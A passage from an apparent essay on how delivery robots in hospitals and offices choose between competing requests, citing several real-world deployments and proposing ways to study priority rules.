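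The setting probably made people kinder to the robot than they would be elsewhere. The snacks were free, the participants worked in a computer science school, and they knew the robot was recording them. The study had no similar floor without a robot for comparison, nor one where a person brought the snacks. The neighbours' new habit of chatting might therefore have come from the robot, the free food or the fixed times when everybody had a reason to be at their door.

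### Who goes first in buildings today

Few deployments publish a rule for choosing between two people's requests. The rules that outsiders can see are mostly about traffic. Robots at St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim have shared the lifts with staff since 2006, much to the staff's annoyance, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021). In Next Nature's *The Robot Versus the Sign* (2009), a visitor to Stanford Hospital describes riding in a lift with a delivery robot that spun round to face the door and nearly knocked the visitor over. A few years later, a sign above the lift told people not to board with the robot.

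The Stanford sign was presumably a safety measure, but it also gives the robot priority whenever the robot gets into the lift first. A nurse then has to wait for the next ride, even if the robot is carrying something trivial. People in the lift experiments were asked whether they would let a robot go ahead, but the sign leaves staff no choice. This is only one person's account, and it doesn't cover whether staff obeyed the sign.

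At a hospital in Tampere, Finland, people in a pilot of a medicine delivery robot wanted it to signal when it had priority in the corridor, according to Tampere University. They also thought clear guidelines for emergencies were essential. A label or light could signal priority, provided the hospital had decided when the robot's delivery should come first.

When departments share a robot, each may get very little of its time. ChristianaCare's *Charting Nurse-Led Innovation*, the American health system's own report on a three-year pilot that began in 2022, describes three robots shared by more than 80 inpatient units. If each robot worked 12 hours a day, an equal share would be about 27 minutes per unit per day. Travel to a unit at the far end of the building could take up much of that time.

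Another American health system, MultiCare, introduced Moxi delivery robots in 2023 and eventually had 14. It had suspended the programme by 2025, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Nurses said the robots were annoying and got in the way, and administrators said they made no financial sense. The building may be part of the problem in such cases. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, points out that many hospitals are patchworks of buildings joined by long corridors, lifts and stairs, where robots have to work harder.

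Naver's office robots switch to lunch deliveries at noon, which in effect gives all lunch deliveries priority over coffee. The company's account doesn't include the views of people waiting for coffee, and Abe and Colombino's independent video study doesn't cover disputes between people who both want a delivery.

A large building could be a source of better evidence at little extra cost, because a robot service can rarely start everywhere in it on the same day. If managers drew lots to decide which floors went first, researchers could compare those floors with the ones still waiting. The lots should be for whole floors rather than individuals, since Snackbot's customers overheard each other and the Danish porters lost time to robots that worked for somebody else. The researchers would need to record refused requests, trips that people went back to making on foot, and the time bystanders spent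 opening doors and moving boxes.

An office with one robot on one floor could instead switch between two priority rules, such as first come, first served and taking turns. A week of each would be too short, because some people would postpone their errands until the rule suited them, and the first few visits would mostly reflect curiosity. Two months of each would be safer, and if the building has another floor, the order of the rules could be reversed there.
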